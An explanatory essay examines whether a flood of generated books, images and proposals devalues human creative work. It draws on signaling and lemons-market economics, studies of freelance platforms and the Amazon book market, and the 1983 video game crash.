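# Does a flood of cheap generated content devalue human creative work, and is it like spam?

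## What "devalue" can mean, and how the argument runs

Generative AI tools turn a short written instruction into a text, a picture or a recording. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, generated works (those made wholly or largely by such tools) have entered the markets for books, images and music in great numbers. New e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Many writers and artists say that this flood devalues human work, meaning work in which generative AI played no substantial part. The worst of the output is called "slop", a pejorative for low-quality content generated in quantity. Critics often liken it to spam, messages sent in bulk to people who never asked for them.

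A romance novelist who publishes her own e-books on Amazon might spend a year on a novel that is as good as her last one and charge the same $2.99 for it. But the shop now takes in about three times as many new titles a month as when she started, and some of her rivals write far faster than she can. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites one who writes as Coral Hart and reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year, selling roughly 50,000 copies. The novelist's price hasn't changed, but she may have lost income, readers, or the recognition that finishing a novel used to bring, or she may have lost nothing so far.

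### Costs, guesswork and platforms

Most of the cost of a book lies in the first copy. In Amazon's example in *Earn more with us*, delivering an e-book file costs 30 cents. (Printing a 250-page paperback costs $4.00.) The e-book sells for $2.99, and the author's 70 percent royalty is $2.09, or $1.79 after delivery. Listing the book is free. A novelist who values her year of writing at $20,000 therefore needs to sell about 11,200 copies to recover it, while someone who spends $50 on producing a generated novel needs to sell 28. Hart's reported sales average about 250 copies a title, which is far too few for the novelist but about nine times what the generated novel needs.

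Earlier technology mostly made it cheaper to copy a work once it existed. After Amazon launched the Kindle and its self-publishing platform in 2007, authors no longer needed a printer or a publisher's approval, but somebody still had to write the novel. Generative tools have now reduced that work too, though reading a novel still takes hours. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, quote a service that advertises "a fully formatted, human-level book in under 30 minutes". That is an advertising claim, but Hart generated a whole book in 45 minutes during a video interview with The New York Times, according to *AI生成的书卖不动，却让人类作者更穷了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

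Novels, songs and pictures, unlike flour, are also what economists call experience goods. Buyers cannot tell whether a novel is good, or good for them, until they have read a fair part of it. Reimers and Waldfogel build their analysis on the long-standing observation that nobody, including the maker, can predict the quality of a creative product when it enters the market. By "quality" they mean whatever induces people to buy it. Tastes also differ, so buyers have to search for works that suit them, and each search takes time. They rely on cues such as the author's name, the cover, the star rating and the first few pages. They are seldom told whether a machine wrote the text. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to the company but does not pass the information on to shoppers.

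This makes the platform's ranking very important, since few people look far down a list of hundreds of thousands of titles. Hart told The Guardian that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish a new book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). This is one successful seller's view, but if she is right, the ranking directly rewards frequent publication, and a novelist who needs a year for each book starts at a disadvantage however good the books are.

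Platforms also decide how makers get paid, and a royalty on each sale is only one method. Amazon's reading subscription, long known as Kindle Unlimited, costs $11.99 a month; the company renamed it Kindle Plus in October 2026 and left the price alone, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*. Authors in the scheme share a monthly fund. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* gives the rule, which amounts to this:

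payment to an author = fund × (pages subscribers read in her books ÷ pages they read in all books)

In June 2025 the rate was about $0.0043 a page, according to Written Word Media, a company that tracks the fund. A subscriber who finished a 300-page novel earned its author about $1.29. Amazon sets the size of the fund each month, so more reading doesn't necessarily lower the rate. A book that nobody opens earns nothing from the fund, so a hundred thousand unread generated novels cost our novelist no money through this formula. They can hurt her only by making her book harder to find, but a generated novel that subscribers do read competes with her for money from the fund.

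### Five things she might lose

Buyers might pay less for a human work. The novelist Tracy Chevalier expects that if generated novels are cheaper, readers will buy them "the way we buy machine-made jumpers" rather than hand-knitted ones. She was responding to a survey of 258 published British novelists, described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* (2025). But an author who charges less can still take in more money, for example if she halves her price and sells three times as many copies.

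Earnings per work can fall while the price stays the same. The clearest case comes from a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. It charges one price for every image and pays the artist 33 percent of the net price (Goldberg and Lam, *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, 2025). In December 2022 it announced that it would admit generated images to some of its markets but not others, which let the researchers compare changes in the two groups. Newer estimates from the same project, in Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), put the fall in sales of human images at 28 percent. But human artists had also cut their production by 15 percent, and the rate at which human images sold fell by only 5 percent. The 28 percent therefore reflects the loss in human artists' combined earnings, not the loss per image.

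Income can also shrink for reasons other than a flood of generated content. In the Cambridge survey, 39 percent of novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, but one reason was the loss of other work, such as the copywriting and translation that pay for the months they spend writing novels. When a client replaces a novelist's copywriting with AI, she loses income whether or not there is a glut of novels.

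Losing attention is a separate harm from losing money, and it may come long before. In a 2025 ruling on a lawsuit that authors had brought against Meta, the American judge Vince Chhabria suggested that generated books might not affect the sales of well-known authors but could still "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as Publishers Weekly reported. A novelist with a loyal mailing list could earn steady royalties for years while the shop stops showing her books to new readers. The theoretical paper *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource in such markets. It distinguishes falling prices from congestion, the loss that arises when added works make the wanted ones harder to find. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their pictures.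 They found that illustrators who drew the characters most affected by an influx of generated images cut their uploads the most. Since most viewing there is free, a fall in price is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

"Devalue" can also refer to a loss of the information that visible effort carries. A finished novel used to show at least that its author had cared enough to spend months on it. Economists call such an act a signal if it reveals a hidden quality because it is easier for people who have that quality. Research papers illustrate how this information can be lost. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing went with better papers, as measured by peer review and publication, among manuscripts written without a language model's help, but with worse papers among those written with it. Readers who took complex prose as a sign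 of sound research would therefore have been misled about the second group. This could happen even if nobody's pay or readership fell.

Esteem is the hardest of the five to measure. It covers what people think of a work and its maker, and what the work means to them. Some novelists in the Cambridge survey worried that the suspicion of AI use alone would damage their reputation. Such an author could sell as many books as before, but to readers who half assume a machine wrote them. Esteem could also rise. Some respondents foresaw the human novel becoming a "luxury item" beside cheap or free generated fiction, in which case it would be more admired but might support fewer authors. On meaning, Walter Benjamin argued in the 1930s that mechanical reproduction strips an artwork of its "aura", its presence in one time and place. As 凤凰网 points out, he had copies of a single work in mind, while generative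 AI reproduces the act of writing books.

### The argument in four steps

Popular versions of the complaint usually concern pay. The headline of Rogelberg's article in Fortune, *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (2026), has slop books flooding marketplaces at the expense of human authors' paychecks. Put in a form that also covers the other losses, the argument runs:

1. Generative tools make a finished work nearly free to produce.
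2. Makers therefore offer far more works than the available attention and spending can absorb.
3. Audiences cannot sort these works, or do not.
4. Human work therefore loses value in price, earnings per work, attention, the information that effort carries, or esteem.

Critics who say that good work still takes skill and time dispute premise 1. A tool may produce a draft for almost nothing, but a book that people want may still need a person who chooses, rewrites, packages and promotes. Some of the sales records support this. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and classed a book as containing substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of it. The author name with the highest revenue from such books took in $1.7 million, before Amazon's cut, from only eight titles, so sheer volume does not explain the revenue. Still,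 the objection protects the novelist less than it seems to, because a skilled rival with the tools can work much faster than she can.

The step from cheap production to a flood (premise 2) also depends on what makers and platforms do, so falling costs alone do not guarantee a flood. Amazon limits how many books an author may upload in a day, and not everyone who takes up the tools publishes more. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names after a first book with substantial AI text, and 311 of them raised their monthly output. A flood can still come from newcomers and a prolific minority.

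One objection to premise 3 is that readers have always sorted work using reviews, rankings and trusted names. They do seem to manage some sorting. Books with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of the sample in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study but 12.1 percent of sales, although none of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. The stock-image marketplace raises a more awkward problem for both sides. It required a label on every generated image, so buyers knew what they were getting. They bought the generated images, and total sales rose by 82 percent while sales of human images fell. The conclusion can therefore follow from either buyers' confusion or their informed preference, and labels would prevent only the confusion.

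One objection to the conclusion itself comes from history. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* describes the penny ballads that followed the printing press, the hack writers of London's Grub Street in the 1700s, and the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas that ran nonstop shows in the United States by 1908. All of these produced a lot of rubbish, but Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market as the hacks. On this view, floods pass, audiences adapt, and original work may stand out more against the sameness. But the article also says the present case is different because content now costs its makers almost nothing, while it takes up everyone else's attention and makes them doubt what they see. That imbalance is much of the reason the comparison with spam is tempting.

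Economists add that a larger supply may be good for readers. Because nobody knows in advance which books will succeed, more attempts should produce more successes. In Reimers and Waldfogel's example, if 2,000 books enter the market instead of 1,000, with the same distribution of quality, the hundredth-best book will be better than before. If average quality drops, the gain shrinks and may disappear. In a retitled revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they estimate that books containing AI text have raised consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, "only modestly". This bears on whether the flood is bad overall, but it doesn't answer the novelist, because wider choice can benefit readers while her own book earns less, and may even be the reason it earns less.

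## Effort as a signal of skill, and what happens when it becomes cheap

The best-developed theory of the losses our novelist might suffer concerns the loss of information. It comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can choose among applicants whose ability they cannot see. His main example was education. Suppose able people find it easier to get a degree than others do. If employers pay graduates more, able people will get degrees and most others won't. Employers will then find that graduates are better workers, even if nobody learned anything useful at university.

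### The model, with a freelancer's pitch

Suppose a client wants a website and cannot tell skilled applicants from unskilled ones. Each applicant can send a stock message, which costs nothing, or study the job post and write a tailored pitch. A skilled worker quickly sees what the job needs, so the tailored pitch takes $10 worth of her time. An unskilled worker has to look things up, so it takes $40 worth of his. Being thought skilled is worth $25 to either of them because it brings a better chance of the job or a higher fee.

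The client starts by guessing that tailored pitches come from skilled workers. The skilled worker then gains $25 − $10 = $15 by writing one. The unskilled worker would lose $40 − $25 = $15, so he sends the stock message. The client's guess turns out to be right, and nobody has a reason to behave differently. The pitch itself may be of no use to the project, and the client values it only as a sign that the worker is skilled.

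Now suppose a tool cuts the cost to $1 for both workers. Either would gain $24, so both write the pitch. If half the applicants are skilled, half the tailored pitches come from skilled workers. The client no longer has reason to think the writer of a good pitch is better than average, so the $25 reward disappears. But applicants may have to keep sending tailored pitches, since a stock message now looks lazy.

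It is tempting to conclude that a signal works because it is expensive. But expense alone does nothing, as the same $25 reward shows with other costs:

| Cost to skilled worker | Cost to unskilled worker | Who writes the pitch | Can the client tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $40 | Skilled only | Yes |
| $10 | $10 | Both | No |
| $40 | $40 | Neither | No |
| $5 | $20 | Both | No, unless she asks for more |
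| $1 | $1 | Both | No |

The signal works only if a pitch costs the two kinds of worker different amounts and the reward falls between those amounts. In the fourth row, a tool has halved both costs, but the client can restore the signal by expecting a pitch twice as thorough, which brings the costs back to $10 and $40. Asking for more doesn't help her in the last row, because both workers face the same cost. A pitch twenty times as long would cost each of them $20, and both would write it.

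A pitch can also show interest. An economist writing for Knowledge at Wharton points out that language models affect how job applicants signal their interest as well as their quality. Spending half an hour on one application makes sense for someone who badly wants that job, but not for someone applying to 200. A tool that writes all 200 in half an hour also removes this difference in effort between the two applicants.

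Real tools don't help everyone equally, and this can change the result. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, built a model in which the quality of a pitch is the sum of four things:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + luck

How accurately clients judge applicants depends on how the boost varies with expertise. If experts get a much bigger boost, the gap between their pitches and weaker applicants' pitches widens, and clients judge more accurately. If weak applicants get a somewhat bigger boost, the pitches become more alike and accuracy falls. If weak applicants gain so much that their pitches become the more polished ones, clients can learn to treat polish as a warning. Something similar happened with the scientific manuscripts written with language models, where complex prose was associated with worse papers.

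Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. They then asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT raised the judges' errors by 4 to 9 percent on average. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the judges became more accurate. A plausible reason is that poor English had been hiding some of the experts' knowledge.

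### What happened on Freelancer.com

The fullest test is Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes.

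To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model grade each proposal on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five questions concerned tailoring, for instance whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the task. The other four covered general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. Tailoring counted double:

signal = 18/28 × (2 × sum of the five tailoring scores + sum of the four general scores)

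Scores range from 0 to 18. A proposal that was more than 96 percent identical to another by the same worker got zero for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. That is far less effort than a year spent on a novel, but it seems to have been enough to sort workers. Those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, even when the researchers compared quick and slow applications from the same worker. Among hired workers, those with stronger proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Effort explained much of that link, which shrank by 41 percent once the researchers accounted for the time spent.

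Employers acted as if they knew this. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between proposals) raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference was worth a cut of about $15. That is roughly 40 percent less, so employers still gave proposals some weight.

By 2024 a strong proposal no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well, although time spent on the application still did. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average for tailoring, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. Proposals had not all come to look alike, since their scores varied more than before. Employers could still see which were more tailored, but could no longer infer from this who would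 work hard.

All of that comes from records of what people did. Galdin and Silbert's best-known figures come from a simulation. They used the data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and the lowest pay she would accept, along with how much employers valued ability. Then they removed the proposals from this model market, so that workers competed on price and employers saw only facts such as reputation and country. In the simulated market:

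- employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often;
- average wages fell by 5 percent, and the share of jobs filled by 1.5 percent;
- workers' total gains from trade fell by 4 percent, while employers' gains rose by less than 1 percent;
- the total surplus, which combines the two, fell by 1 percent.

More able workers lose out partly because they tend to need higher pay to take a job. When employers can't see ability, they rely more on price, and the cheaper workers are on average less able. The other visible facts don't help much, since they account for only about 3 percent of the variation in estimated ability. Workers who were both very able and expensive were hit hardest, with employers hiring them 24 percent less often.

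The simulation changes one thing and keeps the rest of the market as it was before ChatGPT, so it estimates what the signal was worth. It doesn't measure the market in 2024, when proposals still had some influence and employers gave more weight to reputation. The result matters for the question of devaluation because skilled workers bore most of the loss in the simulation. Employers got weaker work but paid less for it, so they came out about even. If that is right, buyers have little reason of their own to restore the signal.

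### Reviews, or just the price?

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site in more detail. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave its higher-paying members a button that wrote a proposal for them. The researchers could see who had the button and who pressed it, but employers could not. They compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch, across 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a proposal matched those in the job post. This method is cruder than Galdin and Silbert's but led to a similar result.

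Using the AI writing button raised the tailoring of proposals by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to it helped most the workers who had written the most generic proposals. Most workers barely edited the output, and over three quarters of the AI-written proposals were submitted within a minute. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from employers) weakened by 52 percent. Employers relied more on workers' past reviews, and the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22 percent.

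Another of their findings is worse news for people who still write their own proposals. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36 percent among applications sent without the button, compared with 70 percent among those sent with it. Some workers who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT elsewhere, but the pattern suggests that employers gave less weight to everyone's proposals, including the ones that people had worked on. A human work can lose value in this way even if it hasn't changed and no generated work outsells it. Employers who had hired before cut their reliance on tailoring by about half, and newcomers by just over a quarter, so more employers may start to discount proposals as they gain experience.

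Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many workers completed, or what workers charged and earned. This is compatible with the simulated 5 percent fall in wages because the two studies examined different situations. Cui and colleagues followed the market for about five months, during which proposals kept some of their influence and employers relied more on reviews. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals were useless. Who gets hired can also change while the totals stay steady, and most of the simulated damage came from that kind of change.

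Students applying for their first job don't have the reviews that are plentiful on a freelance site. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments on such applicants. In this research, 137 students from Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment. Letters written with ChatGPT scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and weaker writers gained the most.

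But the recruiters were no more inclined to interview these students. The improvement was mostly in the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the passage explaining why the student wanted the job. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with that passage, but it didn't get significantly better. So part of the signal survived, because ChatGPT had not made that passage easier to write well. The students used GPT-3.5 in spring 2024, and today's models are far better, so the surviving part may well be smaller now.

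In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 other recruiters to judge some of the same letters. These recruiters did no better than guessing at identifying which letters involved ChatGPT. When the researchers told them, the recruiters rated the best unassisted letters more highly and were more willing to invite the writers, so skilled human effort kept its value for recruiters who knew about it. Recruiters who don't know may pay everyone for work of average quality, which can drive good sellers out of a market (economists call this adverse selection).

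*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports less hopeful results for people with a good record. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, another large site, from 2021 to March 2026. To predict how many contracts each worker would win, they used her description of herself, her education and past employment, her reputation on the site, and her hourly rate. They then measured how much each of these contributed to the prediction, and compared categories of work that language models can speed up a lot, such as translation, with categories they can barely speed up.

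After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the first three kinds fell by about 7.8 percent in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones. Reputation's contribution fell too. Some of this is arithmetic, since the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand in those categories fell by about 7 percent. But the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent, and work shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Both effects were larger in the final year. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, meaning that clients come to see workers as interchangeable because they expect anyone with the tools to deliver much the same thing.

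The studies differ on whether reputation came to matter more or less, partly because they make different comparisons. Cui and colleagues compared one site before and after a launch, whereas Siddiq and Zhang compared exposed work with unexposed work. Reputation could have come to matter more everywhere, but with a smaller increase in exposed categories. The stage of hiring also matters. In Cui and colleagues' data, reputation counted for more in deciding whom to contact but not in deciding whom to hire, and the Upwork data record only hires. The stage of hiring can't fully explain the difference, though, because Galdin and Silbert found that reputation did come to matter more in hiring, with a standard deviation of reputation worth $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024.

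Two different things may have happened, perhaps one after the other. At first, clients may still have wanted skilled workers but been unable to recognize them from their proposals, so they looked for other evidence. As the tools improved, clients for some kinds of work may have decided that the worker's skill made less difference, so no evidence of skill would have mattered much. The timing fits, since the Freelancer.com data end in 2024 and the Upwork effects grew until 2026, but nobody has tested this sequence directly.

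The two explanations imply different futures for our novelist. If readers want what she offers but can't pick it out, better proof of her skill would help her. If they are equally happy with a generated romance, it would help only with readers who care about human effort for its own sake.

### From pitches to finished works

This evidence all concerns people applying for work or money. In a Columbia Business School article, Nataliya Wright, one of Cowgill's co-authors, says the findings are relevant to nearly any field where persuasion and expertise meet, including screenwriting. That is reasonable when a producer hears a pitch for an unwritten script, but much less obvious when the work is finished.

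A client has to choose a programmer before seeing the program, but someone buying a picture can look at it first. If a café owner likes how a print looks on her wall, knowing that it took 60 hours won't tell her anything more about how it looks. Spence's model requires a quality that the buyer can't see, and the quicker a work is to inspect, the less remains hidden. A picture takes a few seconds and a song about three minutes, but a 300-page novel might take eight hours. Readers therefore have to rely on outward signs far more than picture buyers do, so losing those signs should hurt novelists more than illustrators who sell finished prints.

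Illustrators who work on commission are in a different position, because their clients are buying pictures that don't exist yet. A portfolio is the closest thing in art to the freelancer's proposal. Ten paintings of the same character used to be good evidence that the artist could paint an eleventh, but now someone who can't draw can show ten generated ones. This need not mislead a client who only wants another image in the same style, since the applicant can probably generate that too, but it does mislead a publisher who needs the character to look the same across 30 pages and needs specific corrections, such as a change to the left hand on page 12.

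The Upwork results provide little evidence about such artists. The study rates photography and music production as barely exposed because its exposure score measures how much a language model could speed up the work and doesn't cover image or music generators.

Editors and agents can no longer rely on signs of effort to screen submissions. A complete manuscript of 90,000 words once set a committed writer apart from a dabbler, but now that a tool can produce one in under an hour, it no longer does. A covering letter that discusses the agent's other authors loses its value as a sign of interest for the same reason. Editors can still judge the pages, so their final decisions may be as good as ever, but they have to read more to reach them.

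Covers work slightly differently, because a designer charges good and bad authors the same fee, but a good author earns more from the cover. If a professional cover costs $500 and persuades 150 more people to buy a book that earns its author $2 a copy, a weak book brings in an extra $300 and the cover loses money. Readers of a good book also recommend it and buy the sequel, which might add another 250 sales and raise the total to $800. Paying for the cover therefore makes sense only for an author who believes in her book, so readers are fairly sensible to treat a professional cover as a sign of quality. But if a generated cover looks just as good and costs $5, both authors will have one, and readers won't be able to use covers to tell their books apart.

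Blurbs, the praise on a book's back cover, should remain more reliable than signals based on effort. A well-known novelist who praises a bad book risks her readers' trust, and she risks much less by praising a good one. Generative tools can write the blurb for her, but they don't reduce that risk. The signal still depends on the endorser having read the book and on readers being able to check that the praise is real, neither of which was guaranteed before AI.

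### What can take effort's place

Under Spence's model, any replacement signal must still be much harder for unskilled people to produce than for skilled people when both have the tools. When Cowgill and colleagues let candidates use ChatGPT, employers' and investors' demand for other, costlier information, such as background investigations and market research, rose by about 6 to 9 percent.

A track record passes the test fairly well, since years of satisfied clients or readers are hard to fake. It is still useful if the maker uses AI, because the reviews then show how well she works with it. But a record only discourages bad work from people who have to keep their name. Coral Hart published under 21 pen names, and a seller who can start again under a new one loses little when readers dislike a book. Records also favour people who already have them. A first novel may be excellent, but readers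 have no earlier books to judge its author by. Cui and colleagues raise this worry about new freelancers, and Judge Chhabria has a similar worry about the next Agatha Christie.

Live demonstration gives newcomers a better chance to show their skill. An illustrator can sketch during a video call, and a songwriter can play in a room. The organizers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, require a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. They explain in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Explaining a proof can signal understanding because it is easier for people who understand the proof than for people who don't. A recording is weaker evidence than a conversation, though, because an author can read out a generated script but can't prepare as easily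 for unexpected questions. Demonstrations can also reward the wrong skill, since plenty of good novelists are poor performers.

Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs, in which employers learn about workers by watching them work. A publisher, for example, could pay three illustrators for one page each before choosing one for the book. However, trials and interviews take more of the buyer's time or money than reading proposals did. An employer with 60 applicants might have time to interview only five, and would still have to choose which five. Past reviews are the easiest way to choose, so a skilled newcomer may never get the interview that would have shown what she can do.

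## When buyers cannot tell who made a work

Employers on Freelancer.com could still rely on reviews when proposals stopped being useful. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof asked what happens when buyers have no way to judge quality. He used the example of used cars, where the seller knows whether the car is a lemon (a defective car) and the buyer doesn't.

### The model, with novels instead of cars

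Suppose a good novel is worth $10 to a reader and a bad one $2. A good one costs its author $7 a copy, once she has spread her year of work over the copies she expects to sell. A bad one costs almost nothing. Readers can't tell them apart before paying, but they know roughly how many of each are on sale. If 80 percent are good, a reader will pay up to

0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $2 = $8.40

That covers the good author's costs, so she keeps writing, although she gets $1.60 less than her book is worth to its readers. Now suppose so many bad novels arrive that only 40 percent are good. Readers will then pay at most

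0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $2 = $5.20

The good author would lose $1.80 a copy, so she stops writing. The tipping point is 62.5 percent, where the average novel is worth exactly $7. Once the good authors have stopped, only bad novels remain and the price falls to $2, even though readers would have paid $7 or more for a good one.

This adverse selection can also happen in stages. Suppose half of the good authors can get by on $5 a copy. At a price of $5.20 they stay and the other good authors leave, so of every 100 novels originally on sale, 20 good and 60 bad ones remain. Only a quarter are now good, so readers will pay just $4, and the remaining good authors leave too.

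### Hidden quality and hidden origin

A reader may finish a generated novel, enjoy it and never learn that a machine wrote it. Economists call a feature that buyers can't check even after using the product a credence quality. Another example is whether eggs came from free-range hens. By contrast, buyers find out through use that a car is a lemon or a novel is dull.

How much this matters depends on the reader. A reader who only wants a good story values a good novel at $10 whether it is human or generated, so hidden origin makes no difference. Another reader likes to know that a person wrote the book, and values a good human novel at $10 but an equally enjoyable generated one at only $6. If she can't tell which is which and half the novels are human, she will pay $8. Human authors with costs of $7 can cover them by selling to readers like her until the human share drops below 25 percent.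 Those authors then leave, even though every novel on sale is a good read.

Readers often treat a work's origin as a clue to its quality. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 reviews of three stars or fewer, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing. Others gave evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Reviewers who raised AI also complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Readers can therefore suspect a human author with a bland style of using AI and fail to notice when a skilled user has relied on it.

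### How well creative markets fit the model

Akerlof's result depends on buyers who learn nothing about quality before they pay, sellers with no track record, and a price that can fall to match the average quality. Economists disagree about whether even used cars meet these conditions, and creative works meet them less well.

Samples let buyers inspect part of a work. The first chapter of a novel shows the prose but not whether the plot holds together, and an author can polish that chapter and neglect the rest. Samples are less useful for checking who made the work. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that the short previews on bookselling sites make it hard to see which books are AI-generated.

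Refunds move the risk to the seller. A reader who can return a bad novel loses only the time she spent reading, so she can offer nearly the full $10. Amazon's reading subscription has a similar effect because it pays authors by the page read, so an author earns only about 4 cents from a subscriber who gives up after ten pages. But someone who enjoys a generated novel has no reason to return it or stop reading, so neither arrangement helps with the problem of not knowing who wrote a book.

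Reviews pass on what earlier buyers learned, but a star rating can hide it. The book that drew the most suspicion in Dibia's study had 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Reviewers suspected AI in only 4.4 percent of the critical reviews overall, but in 13 of 37 for books about generative AI and 5.7 percent for gardening books. Dibia collected the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and oversampled one-star ones, so these figures describe the criticism shoppers are most likely to see, not what readers in general think. Reviews can also be fake, and *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) warns that generative AI may make fake ones far cheaper to produce in bulk.

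An author's reputation gives readers good reason to expect another enjoyable book, even if no human writes it. Chakrabarty and colleagues speculate that a prolific AI-assisted pen name could become a brand, with fans who like getting new books quickly. They had no data to test this, and they also could not test their suspicion that such books sell better because nobody discloses the AI text.

The model changes if prices are fixed, for example if a shop charges $8 for every novel. Readers who already know our novelist's work still pay her $8, however many bad books are on sale, so her price doesn't fall to $5.20. But readers who value the average novel at $5.20 won't pay $8 for one by an author they don't know. Established authors therefore keep their income, while newcomers lose sales instead of having to cut their prices.

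These defences make a complete collapse unlikely as long as readers can still recognize a book they like. But almost all of them address quality, so they do little for readers who care whether a human wrote it. Online bookshops now sell a mixture of AI and human work, and these readers may come to distrust human authors too. Dibia cites earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trusted AI-written material less when they believed they were looking at such a mixture.

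### Did bad games cause the crash of 1983?

The best-known case of bad products supposedly wrecking a creative market is the North American video game crash. In the Video Game History Foundation's *Ep. 14*, a podcast interview, the historian Alex Smith says annual sales of home console games and equipment fell from about $3.2 billion to between $100 million and $200 million in roughly two years. Atari, the market leader, could not stop other companies from making cartridges for its console, and many of them knew little about making good games. In Maryland Smith's *Here's What Killed Atari* (2021), the business professors Peng Huang and Yi Xu blame the company's fall on too many "lemon" games.

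Smith, who has interviewed many of the executives involved, disagrees. He agrees that there were plenty of bad games, but says the industry had supplied about twice as many cartridges as people wanted, so half would have gone unsold even if every game had been brilliant. During the shortages of 1980 and 1981, shops and distributors had learned to exaggerate their orders. A business that could sell 200,000 copies would ask for 400,000, expecting to receive half. In 1982 the manufacturers caught up and filled these inflated orders. Atari planned its production as if nobody else were making games for its console, and its accounts didn't match payments to orders, so it couldn't see which customers had unsold stock.

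Shops then cleared the surplus at $5 a game or less, alongside new games at $34 to $39. Buyers' ignorance did matter here, because parents bought most of the games. Smith imagines a parent choosing five cheap cartridges over the expensive one the child had asked for because they all looked much the same. He also thinks poor quality somewhat damaged trust. Atari's Pac-Man sold about 7.9 million copies in 1982, but it was a disappointing version of the arcade game and probably made people warier of Atari's next big releases.

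One of those was E.T., which popular accounts often blame for the whole crash. It sold badly. Atari's records show net sales of 2.9 million in 1982 and minus 600,000 in 1983, because returns exceeded new sales. But the Video Game History Foundation's *Review Roundup* converted nine reviews from the time to an average score of 67 out of 100. It treats the game as a symptom of the industry's problems rather than a cause.

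The crash is therefore weak evidence for Akerlof's mechanism and a poor guide to books. Unsold cartridges took up space and tied up money, so shops dumped them at prices that good games couldn't match. Unsold e-books take up no shelf space, so nobody needs to clear them. Nintendo blocked unlicensed cartridges with a lockout chip and limited most outside publishers to five games a year. These measures addressed overproduction and bad quality at the same time, so the recovery doesn't settle which of them caused the crash. Exclusion also may not be the best remedy for bad quality. In a mathematical model that Huang and Xu built with Gaoyan Lyu, a platform always did better by subsidizing good developers than by shutting out bad ones.

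### Ways to reveal origin

The most direct remedy is to label generated works. Tianxin Zou, a marketing professor, helped build an economic model in which middling AI content harms audiences and professionals by making good work harder to find. In the University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both*, Zou argues that clear labels would solve this because people could go straight to the professionals. But sellers have no reason to add a label they expect to put buyers off, as the undisclosed AI text in Amazon's novels suggests.

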